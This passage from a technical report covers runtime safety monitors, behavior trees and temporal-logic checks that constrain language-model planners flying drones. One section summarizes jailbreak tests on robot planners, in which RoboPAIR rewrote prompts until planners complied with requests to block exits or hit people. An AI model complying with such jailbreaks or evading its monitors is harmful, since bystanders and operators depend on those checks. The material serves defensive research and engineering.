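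In a test on two real quadrotors whose controller had ordered both to the same point, the filter kept them apart. The onboard computers predicted the possible states in under 5 milliseconds and chose the correction in under 1, fast enough to update the command 100 times a second. The mathematical model restricted each quadrotor to a vertical plane, and adding dimensions would make the prediction slower.

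Engineers disagree about how smooth these filters are. Hobbs and colleagues say that the gradual correction eliminates the jumping between commands that switching can cause. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list rapid toggling near the boundary as one of the filters' main faults. The fence formula suggests that both can be right. An error of one metre in D changes the limit on u by aγ/v, which is 0.13 metres per second squared at 15 metres per second with γ = 0.5. At 1 metre per second, the same error changes the limit by 2 metres per second squared, half the drone's braking power. The filter is therefore smooth when the drone is fast and far from the fence, but with a noisy position sensor its commands may jump as the drone slowly approaches the fence.

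### Keeping an escape plan that the monitor has checked

A simplex design needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance, and this verification can be difficult for a complicated vehicle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control.) The backup can be any program, even a faulty one, because the monitor checks the backup's plans during the flight.

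At each step, the main controller proposes one command. The backup controller adds the commands to follow it, ending in something the vehicle can safely do forever, such as hovering. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the previous one and sends its first command to the vehicle. If the sequence is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor keeps the previous sequence and sends the next command from it.

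Suppose the monitor on the fence drone does this every half second. At 45 metres from the fence, the planner commands another half second at full speed, and the backup adds "brake to a hover". The half second takes 7.5 metres and the stop takes 37.1, for a total of 44.6, so the monitor accepts the sequence. At the next check, the drone is 37.5 metres from the fence. Another half second at full speed would again require 44.6 metres, so the monitor rejects the new sequence and sends the next command from the stored sequence, which is to brake, and the drone stops 40 centimetres short of the fence.

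The safety proof is short. The vehicle starts with a stored sequence that is safe forever, and the monitor replaces it only with another that is safe forever, so the vehicle always has a safe one to follow. The proof holds whatever the main controller and the backup do, but it requires a correct monitor, an accurate model of the vehicle and a permanently safe ending to each stored sequence. A multirotor can land or hover, although it can hover only while its battery lasts. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that fast fixed-wing aircraft could fly in non-intersecting circles until a human steps in.

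In tests on simulated F-16s, Black-Box Simplex used as its backup a set of neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest pass was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious, keeping the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their direct routes.

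However, the simulations take time. The F-16 monitor chose a strategy every two seconds, and its software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating 30 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about eight seconds. Faster code would help, and simulating a single drone braking to a hover takes much less computation. The tests also involved no real aircraft, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be in gusty wind.

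### Handing control back

After the backup has taken over, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the planner. The simplest rule is to return it as soon as the drone is back in the recoverable set, but this can cause control to switch rapidly back and forth. Suppose the backup takes over as the drone approaches the fence, and its braking takes effect. A tenth of a second later, the drone is flying at 14.6 metres per second, 35.6 metres from the fence, and needs 35.5 metres to stop, so the monitor returns control. If the planner's waypoint is still beyond the fence, the drone speeds up and the backup takes over again at the next check.

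Desai and colleagues prevent this by requiring the vehicle to recover further before the planner regains control. They define a safe region, in which the backup can keep the vehicle, and a smaller "safer" region inside it. The monitor runs once every period Δ and switches to the backup if any command could take the vehicle out of the safe region within 2Δ. Looking two periods ahead ensures that the backup runs at least once before the vehicle can leave. The monitor returns control to the planner only in the safer region, where no command could take the vehicle out of the safe region within 2Δ. The backup must also be able to bring the vehicle into the safer region eventually, or the planner would never regain control.

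A narrower gap between the regions lets the planner fly more of the mission in place of the slow backup, but control may switch back and forth more often. In Desai and colleagues' test, a drone took 10 seconds on average to fly a course with the unverified controller, which could hit obstacles, and 24 seconds with the backup alone. It took 14 seconds with switching in both directions.

Desai and colleagues also ran 104 hours of simulated flight, in which the unverified controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had correctly ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the backup in time. Depending on whether the 109 takeovers include the crashes, the backup was late in roughly a quarter to a third of the emergencies. Desai and colleagues believe that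 an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes. The same delay could occur if the backup shares an ordinary computer with a language model. The simulated conditions were also easy, with no wind and a complete map of fixed obstacles.

Even after the drone has physically recovered, the monitor should keep control until the language-model planner has received the refusal and sent a new command that passes the checks. If the planner's next waypoint is still beyond the fence, the drone will head back towards it however far the backup has moved it away. Each return of control would then repeat the attempted violation, and these retries affect how well the envelope contains accumulated errors.

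For some limits, the backup needs to keep control much longer. Hobbs and colleagues call a design "latched" if the backup stays in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a human operator's decision. For battery safety, Desai and colleagues' backup lands the drone, and the planner gets control back only when the charge is above 85%, which in practice means after somebody has recharged the battery.

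### The cost of a small recoverable set

A small recoverable set makes the monitor intervene when the drone could still have carried on. For example, a fixed-wing drone flying at 15 metres per second cannot stop, so its backup has to turn away from the fence. If it can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, its turning radius is v²/a, or 56.3 metres. The same delay and position error as before add 9 metres, so the turn has to begin 65.3 metres from the fence. The braking multirotor could have flown 28 metres closer before it had to brake.

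Engineers can sometimes enlarge the set without changing the vehicle. Jäger and colleagues did this for a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned path. Before the robot drove, they calculated, for each range of path curvature, the positions and headings from which a backup could return it to the path without exceeding that limit. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the results for the curvature ahead, which give a larger set than one that has to work for every bend.

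The robot also has two backups. One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more situations, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers faster. The monitor accepts a command if either backup could recover from the resulting state. During a recovery, the monitor can start with the slow backup and switch to the fast one once the robot is close enough to the path.

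Jäger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each design, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run. When the monitor took over, the robot was on average 0.439 metres from the path with both backups available, 0.406 metres with only the slow backup and 0.392 metres with only the fast one. Having both backups therefore gave the main controller about 8% more room than having the slow backup alone. No run broke the one-metre limit.

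The real robot needed a larger margin than the robot in simulation. The monitor repeated its check every 0.05 seconds. Predicting one step ahead was enough in the idealized simulation but led to violations on the real robot in every configuration. With a half-second prediction, the robot stayed within the limit in all 86 interventions from the two backups tested separately, but exceeded it in 3 of 43 when they were paired. Those failures occurred when the monitor switched directly to the fast backup. Predicting 0.75 seconds ahead eliminated them, but a longer prediction also makes the monitor take over earlier, which loses some of the room gained by adding the second backup.

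Each decision took only 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, because the robot's computer just looked up results calculated in advance. Those calculations took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. They would be harder for a drone, which moves in three dimensions and can fail in more ways, and the 8% gain may not carry over.

Backups for different limits can also conflict. A climb that avoids the ground may take a drone into the path of another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. A design that considers the limits together in one decision can find a manoeuvre that respects both, but it costs more to develop. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes the Air Force Research Laboratory's system for fighter jets, which takes this combined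 approach to avoiding both the ground and other aircraft.

### The F-16 system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona, is the best precedent in regular service for a monitor that takes control. It uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot starts the recovery when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

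According to Hobbs and colleagues, the collision avoidance system's designers ranked its priorities as do no harm first, do not interfere second, and prevent collisions third. Under the first priority, the system must not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. Under the second, the system stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.

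The system would not have protected pilots for long if it had annoyed them. In a study of its development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers therefore needed to know how late a recovery could start. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers counted a recovery as free of nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which the aircraft would just scrape the ground.

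The same rule can be applied to the fence. With an exact position reading, the drone would just reach the fence if the backup took over 34.1 metres away from it. The drone covers 22.5 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a takeover less than 56.6 metres from the fence would not count as a nuisance. The simplex switch at 37.1 metres passes easily. The barrier filter with γ = 0.5 starts at 61.1 metres and fails, although its first corrections are so slight that an operator might not notice them. The rule therefore suits a sudden takeover better than a gradual correction.

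The system has a good record. Air Combat Command reports that the laboratory's test programme, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 recoveries. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in quantity in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had it, and the Arizona rescue that May was the fourth save. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that the F-35 has carried the system since 2019.

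A drone designer can borrow the method more safely than the numbers. The 1.5 seconds came from pilots' sense of danger, and an alert pilot could be expected to pull up before the system did. A language model that sends a command every few seconds may never react to the fence. A human operator may have good reasons to use the off switch, but the planner should have no access to it. The rule about failed subsystems applies directly to drones. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter that uses the planner's own corrupted camera stream or map can fail along with the planner. If the drone's position estimate is off by 20 metres instead of 3, the drone may cross the fence under any of these methods without the monitor registering a violation.

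### AI at the controls of the X-62A

The F-16 system normally protects a human pilot, but the X-62A has flown with machine-learning software in control. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and fly under experimental software. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported that three companies and a university laboratory had flown their AI programs on it, with a safety pilot aboard to take control if needed. In 2023 the AI flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

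During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that would have disconnected the AI, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that there were also fail-safes and that, by DARPA's account, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. This is encouraging evidence about the AI, but with no need for a pilot to take over, it shows little about how well the protection around the AI works. More recently, the AI has taken on tactical decisions. Defense One (2026) reported that in late 2025 the AI detected and evaded a simulated missile without the pilot's control.

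A different set of flights tested the protection itself. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter based on control barrier functions that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter flew on the X-62A in September 2024 and completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Such a pilot tests a filter hard, perhaps harder than software trying to fly well would. But because the pilot was human, these flights did not test the filter around an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations that put a barrier filter around a neural-network controller in a detailed model of the X-62A.

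All of these controllers steer an aircraft from moment to moment. They send roll rates, pitch rates or similar commands, which a filter can adjust by a few per cent.

### When commands arrive as waypoints or tasks

A language model sends much coarser commands, such as a waypoint or an order to photograph a pier, and may take several seconds to send the next one. The monitor has to check more often than that. If it checked the fence drone only when a new command arrived, every three seconds, the drone could fly 45 metres between checks. The monitor would then have to refuse any flight closer to the fence once the drone was 82.1 metres away, more than twice its stopping distance. Ten checks a second would cut the extra distance to 1.5 metres.

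Switching works with any kind of command because the monitor needs only the vehicle's state and a backup that can act on it. It can brake the vehicle without interpreting a command such as "photograph the pier". This makes switching the easiest method to use with a language model, and it may be enough for a multirotor that can hover over open ground. However, switching interrupts the task, and the planner then has to replan from wherever the backup leaves the drone.

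A barrier filter works better one level down, on the velocities or accelerations that the flight software calculates between waypoints. There it can slow the drone near a boundary or correct for a gust without cancelling the task, which is useful in narrow corridors like the one in SAIF Autonomy's trial. It is much less suitable for the waypoint itself, because a choice between two piers can't be adjusted slightly.

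A filter can also leave a drone stuck. If the waypoint is on the far side of a forbidden area, the filter may hold the drone at the boundary while the planner keeps sending it forward. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test with a tiny Crazyflie drone, where the filter worked on waypoints. The main controller's only goal was to reach a worksite. With no filter, or with one that enforced only the safety rule, the drone got trapped or crashed. It completed the mission only when the filter also enforced the mission's other requirements, including a rule against entering one area before visiting another.

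Black-Box Simplex suits waypoints well because the planner's slowness leaves time for the simulation. Before accepting a waypoint, the monitor can simulate the flight to it, followed by a stop or a return home. The backup can be the autopilot's ordinary return function, even if nobody has proved it safe in every situation, because the simulation checks the particular return the drone would fly. If the language model then takes ten seconds to answer, or never answers, the drone still has a stored plan to follow. The weak point is the prediction, since a braking manoeuvre lasts about four seconds but a flight to a waypoint and home may last ten minutes, during which the wind can change and another aircraft can appear.

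Most small drones should probably simulate each leg before accepting it and run a fast switch to catch whatever the simulation missed. A barrier filter is worth adding if the drone has to work close to its limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design of this kind for uncrewed aircraft, with separate monitors for the aircraft's stability, its flight between waypoints, the waypoints themselves and the allocation of tasks. Each layer has its own backup, so a bad waypoint need not trigger an emergency manoeuvre.

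The upper layers have to check more than distances and speeds. A waypoint can be inside every fence and within reach of home, yet leave too little battery for the rest of the survey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor for self-driving vehicles that checks, before accepting a high-level command, whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

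## Checking whole plans with behavior trees and mission rules

A monitor that checks commands one at a time can miss a mistake in their order. Suppose the bridge quadrotor may photograph the north pier only after the operator has confirmed that a maintenance crew has left. The commands to fly to the pier and take a photograph are each acceptable on their own, and a plan that issues them before the confirmation breaks no height limit or geofence. To catch the mistake, the monitor needs both the plan and the rule in a form that software can analyse. Plans are commonly written as behavior trees, and rules in temporal logic.

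### How a behavior tree chooses an action

A behavior tree is a tree of conditions and actions that selects which action a machine runs at a given moment. Game programmers developed the idea to control characters, and roboticists later adopted it (Colledanchise and Ögren, *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, 2017). Software re-evaluates the tree many times a second by sending a signal, called a tick, from the root down the branches from left to right. Every node that receives the tick returns success, failure or running.

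The conditions and actions are the leaves of the tree. A condition, such as "the battery is above 30%", returns success if it is true and failure if it is false. An action, such as "fly to waypoint 2", returns running while it is under way, success when it finishes and failure if it cannot finish.

The nodes above the leaves control where the tick goes. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and moves on only when a child returns success. If a child returns failure or running, the sequence stops and returns the same result. A fallback node also ticks its children from left to right, but it moves on only when a child fails, so its children are alternatives in order of preference.

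A finite state machine, the older way to switch between activities, gives each activity its own list of transitions to the others. If any activity can follow any other, n activities need n(n − 1) transitions. Eight activities need 56, and a ninth adds 16 more. A new branch in a behavior tree only has to return one of the three results, so a planner can edit trees safely much more easily.

### A patrol tree that the planner can only partly edit

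Suppose a drone patrols a reservoir. Its tree could look like this:

- Root (sequence)
  - Geofence guard (fallback)
    - Condition: the drone can still stop inside the fence
    - Action: brake and move away from the fence
  - Battery guard (fallback)
    - Condition: the charge covers the flight home plus a reserve
    - Action: fly home and land
  - Link guard (fallback)
    - Condition: a message from the operator arrived in the last 10 seconds
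    - Action: hover for 30 seconds, then fly home and land
  - Patrol (sequence with memory)
    - Action: fly to the dam
    - Action: photograph the gate
    - Action: fly to the pump house

On a normal tick, all three conditions succeed, so the guards return success without running their actions and the tick reaches the patrol branch. If the charge drops too low, the battery condition fails and its fallback starts the flight home, which returns a status of running. The root sequence then stops before it ticks the patrol branch, and the branch's current action ends.

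The patrol branch needs memory so that it can skip steps it has finished. Otherwise, once the drone left the dam for the pump house, the next tick would run the first action again and send the drone back to the dam. The root must not have memory, because it has to check the guards again on every tick.

The order of the guards also matters, because while one guard is flying the drone, the tree checks only the guards to that guard's left. In this tree, the fence guard is to the left of the battery guard, so the tree still checks the fence while the drone flies home. If the battery guard came first, nothing in the tree would stop the drone from crossing the fence on the way home.

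Two guards can also conflict. If home is outside the fence, a drone with a low battery will fly to the fence, back away and try again until its charge runs out. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, discuss a similar case in which the charger is outside the safe area. They give each objective a control barrier function and drop the lowest-ranked objectives first when no command can satisfy them all. That keeps the drone inside the fence but doesn't get it home, so the designer should find the conflict before take-off.

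Designers have used this layout for real vehicles. *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) describes a tree for an autonomous underwater vehicle that checks safety before it starts any mission task.

Now suppose a language model may rewrite the patrol branch but nothing else. Ögren and Sprague define a branch's influence region as the states in which changing that branch could change what the vehicle does. For the fourth child of the root sequence, that region is

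I₄ = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃,

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of states in which each guard returns success. They prove that outside the influence region, no change to the branch alters the command that the tree sends. Once the battery guard has taken over, the planner can rewrite the patrol in any way and the drone will still fly home.

For this protection to work, the software has to deny the planner write access to the guards and the root, and protect the data that the guards read. Nodes in a behavior tree share a memory called the blackboard, and a patrol action that overwrites the home position there could defeat the battery guard without editing it. Every leaf also has to return immediately. If a leaf waits eight seconds for a language model to answer, the guards are not ticked during that time. The leaf should send the request and return the status "running" until the answer arrives.

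### What the safety proofs assume

The influence region shows which branch is in control, but it doesn't show that a guard takes over early enough. Colledanchise and Ögren prove a separate result for a sequence of two subtrees, a guard T₁ followed by a task T₂. Let O be the set of states to avoid, such as an empty battery. They call T₁ safeguarding if it meets two requirements:

- From every state in a starting region I, it avoids O and reaches its success region S within a bounded time.
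- I includes every reachable state within a distance d of S.

If T₁ is safeguarding and T₂ never moves the state by d or more in one step, a vehicle that starts in I never enters O. The starting region I serves the same purpose as the recoverable set in a simplex design. T₂ can be any subtree that respects the step limit, so the result holds even if a language model wrote T₂ badly.

In their battery example, the guard sends a robot to its charger when the charge falls to 20%. The robot is never more than 100 units from the charger, and travel uses 0.1 percentage points per unit, so the trip needs at most 10 points. The task may use up to 5 points between ticks. In the worst case, the robot has just over 20% at one tick and just over 15% at the next, and it reaches the charger with about 5%. If it could go 200 units away, the trip would need 20 points and the robot would run out of charge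 on the way. The proof of the battery guard therefore depends on a distance limit, which the geofence provides on the patrol drone.

Colledanchise and Ögren also prove bounds on how long a tree takes to succeed. If subtree T₁ always succeeds within time τ₁ and subtree T₂ within τ₂, their sequence succeeds within τ₁ + τ₂, as long as T₂ does not undo what T₁ achieved. A robot that opens a door and then knocks it shut on the way through breaks this condition. A fallback has the same time bound if T₂ leaves the robot in a state from which T₁ can succeed. For example, "photograph the gate" fails when the drone is too far away, and "fly to the gate" then brings it close enough.

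These results are much harder to apply to a language model's branch, because an engineer would have to show that every action in the branch finishes within a known time. Colledanchise and Ögren call that assumption fairly strong even for an ordinary robot, which may fail to grasp an object. An engineer can therefore prove that the patrol drone will keep enough charge to get home, but may not be able to prove that it will ever complete a patrol.

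### Searching a tree for failures

A model checker is a program that examines every state a system can reach. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that passes a behavior tree, a model of its surroundings and a list of properties to a model checker called nuXmv. The checker either confirms each property or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run that violates the property.

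The simplest properties are invariants, such as "the height never exceeds 80", which must hold in every reachable state. Other properties concern what happens over time. In the introductory example, a drone can move in any direction at each step on a 20-by-20 grid. The checker rejects "the drone always reaches its goal eventually", because the drone could fly north and south forever. It confirms "from every state, the drone could still reach its goal", but an operator who wants the patrol done needs the first property.

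Serbinowska and colleagues also rebuilt a drone tree that came with an earlier verification tool, BT2Fiacre, and found that the drone does not always land when its battery is critical. The tree used memory nodes, so after starting a navigation action when the battery was low, it resumed that action on later ticks without repeating the battery checks. If the charge then became critical, the drone kept flying. BT2Fiacre's designers had not listed a battery property, so their tool did not check for this problem.

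Moving the patrol tree to another software library could introduce the same flaw. A sequence in PyTrees, a Python library, corresponds to a "reactive sequence" in BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used C++ library. An engineer who converted the tree by matching names could accidentally give the root a memory, and the guards would stop working once the patrol had started.

Checking is fast enough to repeat whenever the planner proposes a new tree before a flight. The drone tree had about 7.5 million reachable states, and checking its height limit took 87 seconds. Serbinowska and colleagues then replaced the memory nodes with blackboard variables, which cut the tree to about 95,000 states and the check to half a second. On an artificial tree with 2,055 nodes, one property took about 2 seconds to check and another about 154 seconds.

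The proofs apply to a simplified world. In the drone model, positions and heights are whole numbers, and the surroundings change only between ticks. A gust that pushes the drone further than the model allows could violate a property the checker confirmed.

A tree can also include a neural network if the network is small enough. Serbinowska and colleagues tested two networks that steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. There are only 10,000 combinations of position and goal, so they ran each network on all of them and gave the checker a table of the outputs. One network had matched all of its training data and the other had matched 99.95% of it. Both always avoided the obstacles. The first also always reached the goal, but the second could stop partway and stay there.

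Nobody could make such a table for a language model, because it accepts almost any text. It is more practical to check a behavior tree that the language model has written.

### Trees that language models write

Language models can write trees that work most of the time. In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a robot's own computer, on 5,204 pairs of task descriptions and trees. It takes a task description and a list of the robot's actions and writes a tree for BehaviorTree.CPP. On 52 simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, its average success rate was 90.38% (equivalent to 47 tasks) without an example in the prompt and 98.07% (51 tasks) with one. It beat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

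In Izzo and colleagues' system, a program checks each tree before the robot runs it. If the tree has broken syntax or unknown actions, the program rejects it and the language model tries again. If an action later fails and the tree has no alternative that works, the model writes a new subtree, which goes into the running tree after the same check. The check catches invented actions but not trees that do the wrong task, and it would accept a replacement that left out a battery check. On the patrol drone, the software should allow replacements only inside the patrol branch and run a model checker on each one before adding it.

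Success rates for generated trees can be misleading if they leave out the trees that never ran. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) measures form and task success separately for models that take images as well as text. It records how many outputs are valid JSON, a standard data format, and how often they lack required fields or include unnecessary ones. People judge task success only for trees without these faults. If 80 out of 100 trees were well formed and 72 of those did the task, the success rate would be 90% for the trees that ran but 72% for all 100.

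Engineers can avoid malformed trees by writing the tree themselves and letting the model choose among its branches. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on 20 scenarios with 10 runs each. On average, the model interpreted the command correctly 93% of the time, the system activated the right module 92% of the time, and the robot carried out the task 95% of the time. The overall success rate was 96%. If success required passing all three stages, that rate could not exceed 92%, so it must use a looser standard. The 92% is more useful for judging a planner because it means about one command in twelve failed to activate the right module.

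### Two mission rules in symbols

Temporal logic adds time to ordinary logic, so a formula can describe a whole flight. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) presents two versions useful for robots. Linear temporal logic describes the order of events, and signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and deadlines.

The first rule for the bridge flight is "never enter the school grounds":

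G ¬school

G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". The second rule is "do not photograph the pier until the operator has cleared it":

¬photo U clear

U means "until". The formula is slightly too strict, because U also requires the clearance to arrive eventually. If the operator never answers and the drone goes home without taking a photograph, it violates the formula even though it followed the instruction. The weak until, W, removes that requirement, so the correct translation is ¬photo W clear.

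To check a plan, software converts the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that follows the plan one step at a time. The automaton for the second rule starts in a state called "waiting". It moves to "cleared" if a clearance comes first, or to "violated" if a photograph comes first, and then stays in that state. The plan "take off, fly to the pier, photograph, wait for clearance" ends in "violated", and swapping the last two steps fixes it. The automaton relies on the labels in the plan, so a plan to photograph the wrong pier could pass both rules.

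Neither formula contains a deadline. "If the link drops, be home within 120 seconds" needs signal temporal logic:

G(lost → F[0,120] home)

F means "at some moment", and the brackets limit it to the next 120 seconds. Without the brackets, a drone that took an hour would satisfy the rule.

Software can also build a plan from the formulas, which is called synthesis. Tumova and colleagues describe several methods and stress that the guarantees depend on how accurately the model represents the robot and how much computation is practical.

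### Sending a plan back until it passes

Few drone operators can write temporal logic, so researchers have language models translate the rules into it. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) uses the same kind of model for translating and planning. The user supplies a task and its rules in English. The model turns the rules into formulas, and a human expert reviews each one and sends it back if it is wrong. The model then writes a complete plan. The solver Z3 checks rules about individual steps, such as whether a road connects two cities, and the program Spot checks rules about the order of steps.

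If the plan fails, SafePilot gives the model the step that was wrong and the rule it broke, and the model writes a new plan from the beginning. In the main tests, the model had up to 20 attempts. SafePilot also uses the model's confidence in its own output to estimate whether a task is too hard. It splits hard tasks into parts and revises earlier parts if a later one fails.

In one SafePilot example, a driver has to reach cities F and G, and must visit C and D before G. The model's first plan skipped D. After SafePilot reported the broken rule, the model's next plan visited C and D before G and passed the check. That plan uses 11 road segments, but going to D before C would take nine. The checker enforces the order of visits but doesn't check the length of the route, so a drone would also need an energy check.

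Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 block-stacking puzzles with 5 to 13 blocks and 50 route problems with 7 to 15 cities. SafePilot solved more than any of three simpler versions. Models that got only one attempt almost never solved the larger puzzles, and telling a model why its plan had failed worked better than telling it only that the plan was invalid. Even the full system solved fewer puzzles as the number of blocks grew. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and current models would probably need fewer attempts.

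SafePilot releases only plans that satisfy the formulas, but it may reach its limit without releasing one. A drone would need a safe way to wait, such as hovering, and a backup for when its battery runs low. The world is also fixed in the route problems, whereas on a real flight a monitor would have to recheck the rest of the plan as conditions changed, much as the mission-level driving monitor rechecks the remaining checkpoints.

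The weak point is the translation, because Spot will enforce a wrong formula as reliably as a right one. SafePilot's own example shows how easily this can happen. The English rule is "You should have been to C and D before you go to G." The formula that the user approved is

G(¬g U (c ∧ d)),

where g, c and d mean that the driver has already reached each city and ∧ means "and". Because of the U, every plan must visit C and D, even one that never goes to G. A driver who only needed to reach F could obey the English rule by going straight there, but Spot would reject the plan. The mistake does no harm in this problem because G is one of the destinations. A formula that matches the English is G(g → (c ∧ d)), which means that whenever the driver has reached G, the driver has also reached C and D.

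The checker will reject good plans if the formula is too strict and accept bad ones if it is too loose. For example, if a model translated the photography rule as F clear, which means only that clearance arrives at some point, the checker would accept a plan in which the vehicle takes the photograph before clearance arrives.

Xu and colleagues rely on an expert to review the rules, which has to happen only once for each set. This is a good safeguard for rules that stay the same throughout a mission, but reading a formula may not be enough. The reviewer should also run it on a few short plans with obvious answers. Testing a direct trip to F would have exposed the mistake in the city rule. Xu and colleagues want to improve the translations so that experts have less to review, but it would be unwise to cut back on reviews before someone has measured how often the translations are wrong.

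### Writing new rules during the mission

Experts can't review a rule in advance if it depends on what the robot finds. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that writes such rules as the robot explores. Its designer supplies three general rules beforehand: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The robot builds a map of regions and objects as it moves. A second language model, which never sees the user's messages, applies the general rules to the map and writes the results as formulas. For instance, if the map shows a person in a region, the model can write a formula that forbids the command to go there.

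A separate program then checks the planner's proposal with an automaton. If the proposal passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program falls back on the safety formulas alone. The published algorithm rejects the whole plan even if only one step is bad.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They chose seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, and wrote ten versions of each. They tried all 70 in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per method. In the strongest attacks, a program called RoboPAIR rewrote the prompt repeatedly until the planner complied.

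| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the planner alone | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full view of RoboGuard's map and formulas | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. The 35 prompts were five versions each of seven requests, so the trials may not be independent. Even if they were, zero successes in 35 trials would be consistent with a RoboGuard failure rate of up to about 8%.

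Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the program always produces a safe plan "as determined by the safety specifications". The failures in the tests therefore came from missing or wrong formulas. The second model had trouble handling complicated timing rules and recognizing subtle meanings, such as that a hammer can be a weapon. Making it reason step by step before writing the formulas reduced RoboPAIR's success rate in the office-building tests from 12.8% to 4.3%.

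They address mistranslation by shielding the second model from the user and making it reason, and they acknowledge that safety still depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant. Shielding works well against a malicious user but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The planner and the second model were both GPT-4o, so they could easily share a misunderstanding.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one real-world test, the robot's initial map had no people in it, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about them. It added one after the robot found a person, but it would not have done so if the robot had failed to recognize that person. Ravichandran and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation and add that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable where the physics of motion is critical. On a drone, a platform-level monitor can handle the physics of motion.

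### Keeping the final decision away from the language model

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes an automation system for engineering and operations from the company MSBAI. The system gives language models less authority. Learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks every consequential one against hard limits before it reaches a tool or an actuator. The limits have types and units, which should help prevent mix-ups like DroneServer's confusion over heights. A good score on one limit cannot make up for breaking another. A validated physics program or algorithm then makes the final decision. The strongest evidence for GURU comes from airflow simulation and space operations, and its work with teams of aircraft has been in simulation.

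Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a second language model is poorly suited to checking the first because it often has similar training and the same blind spots. In GURU, language models translate what people want into a structured internal language and help them review evidence, but they make no consequential decisions. A wrong translation could still make the system pursue the wrong goal, but it should not be able to change the hard limits, and a person approves consequential actions.

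A drone could combine these approaches. People would write the fixed limits and review the translated mission rules before take-off, and a model could add rules during the flight. RoboGuard joins its formulas with "and", so each new formula can only reduce the number of acceptable plans. If the drone's monitor did the same and the model could not delete or edit the reviewed rules, a bad translation in flight could reject a good plan or fail to add protection, but it could not weaken those rules. The flight home would have to be exempt from the rules the model adds, or a mistaken one could leave the drone with no acceptable way to return.

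## Verifying the monitor, the autopilot and the backup controller

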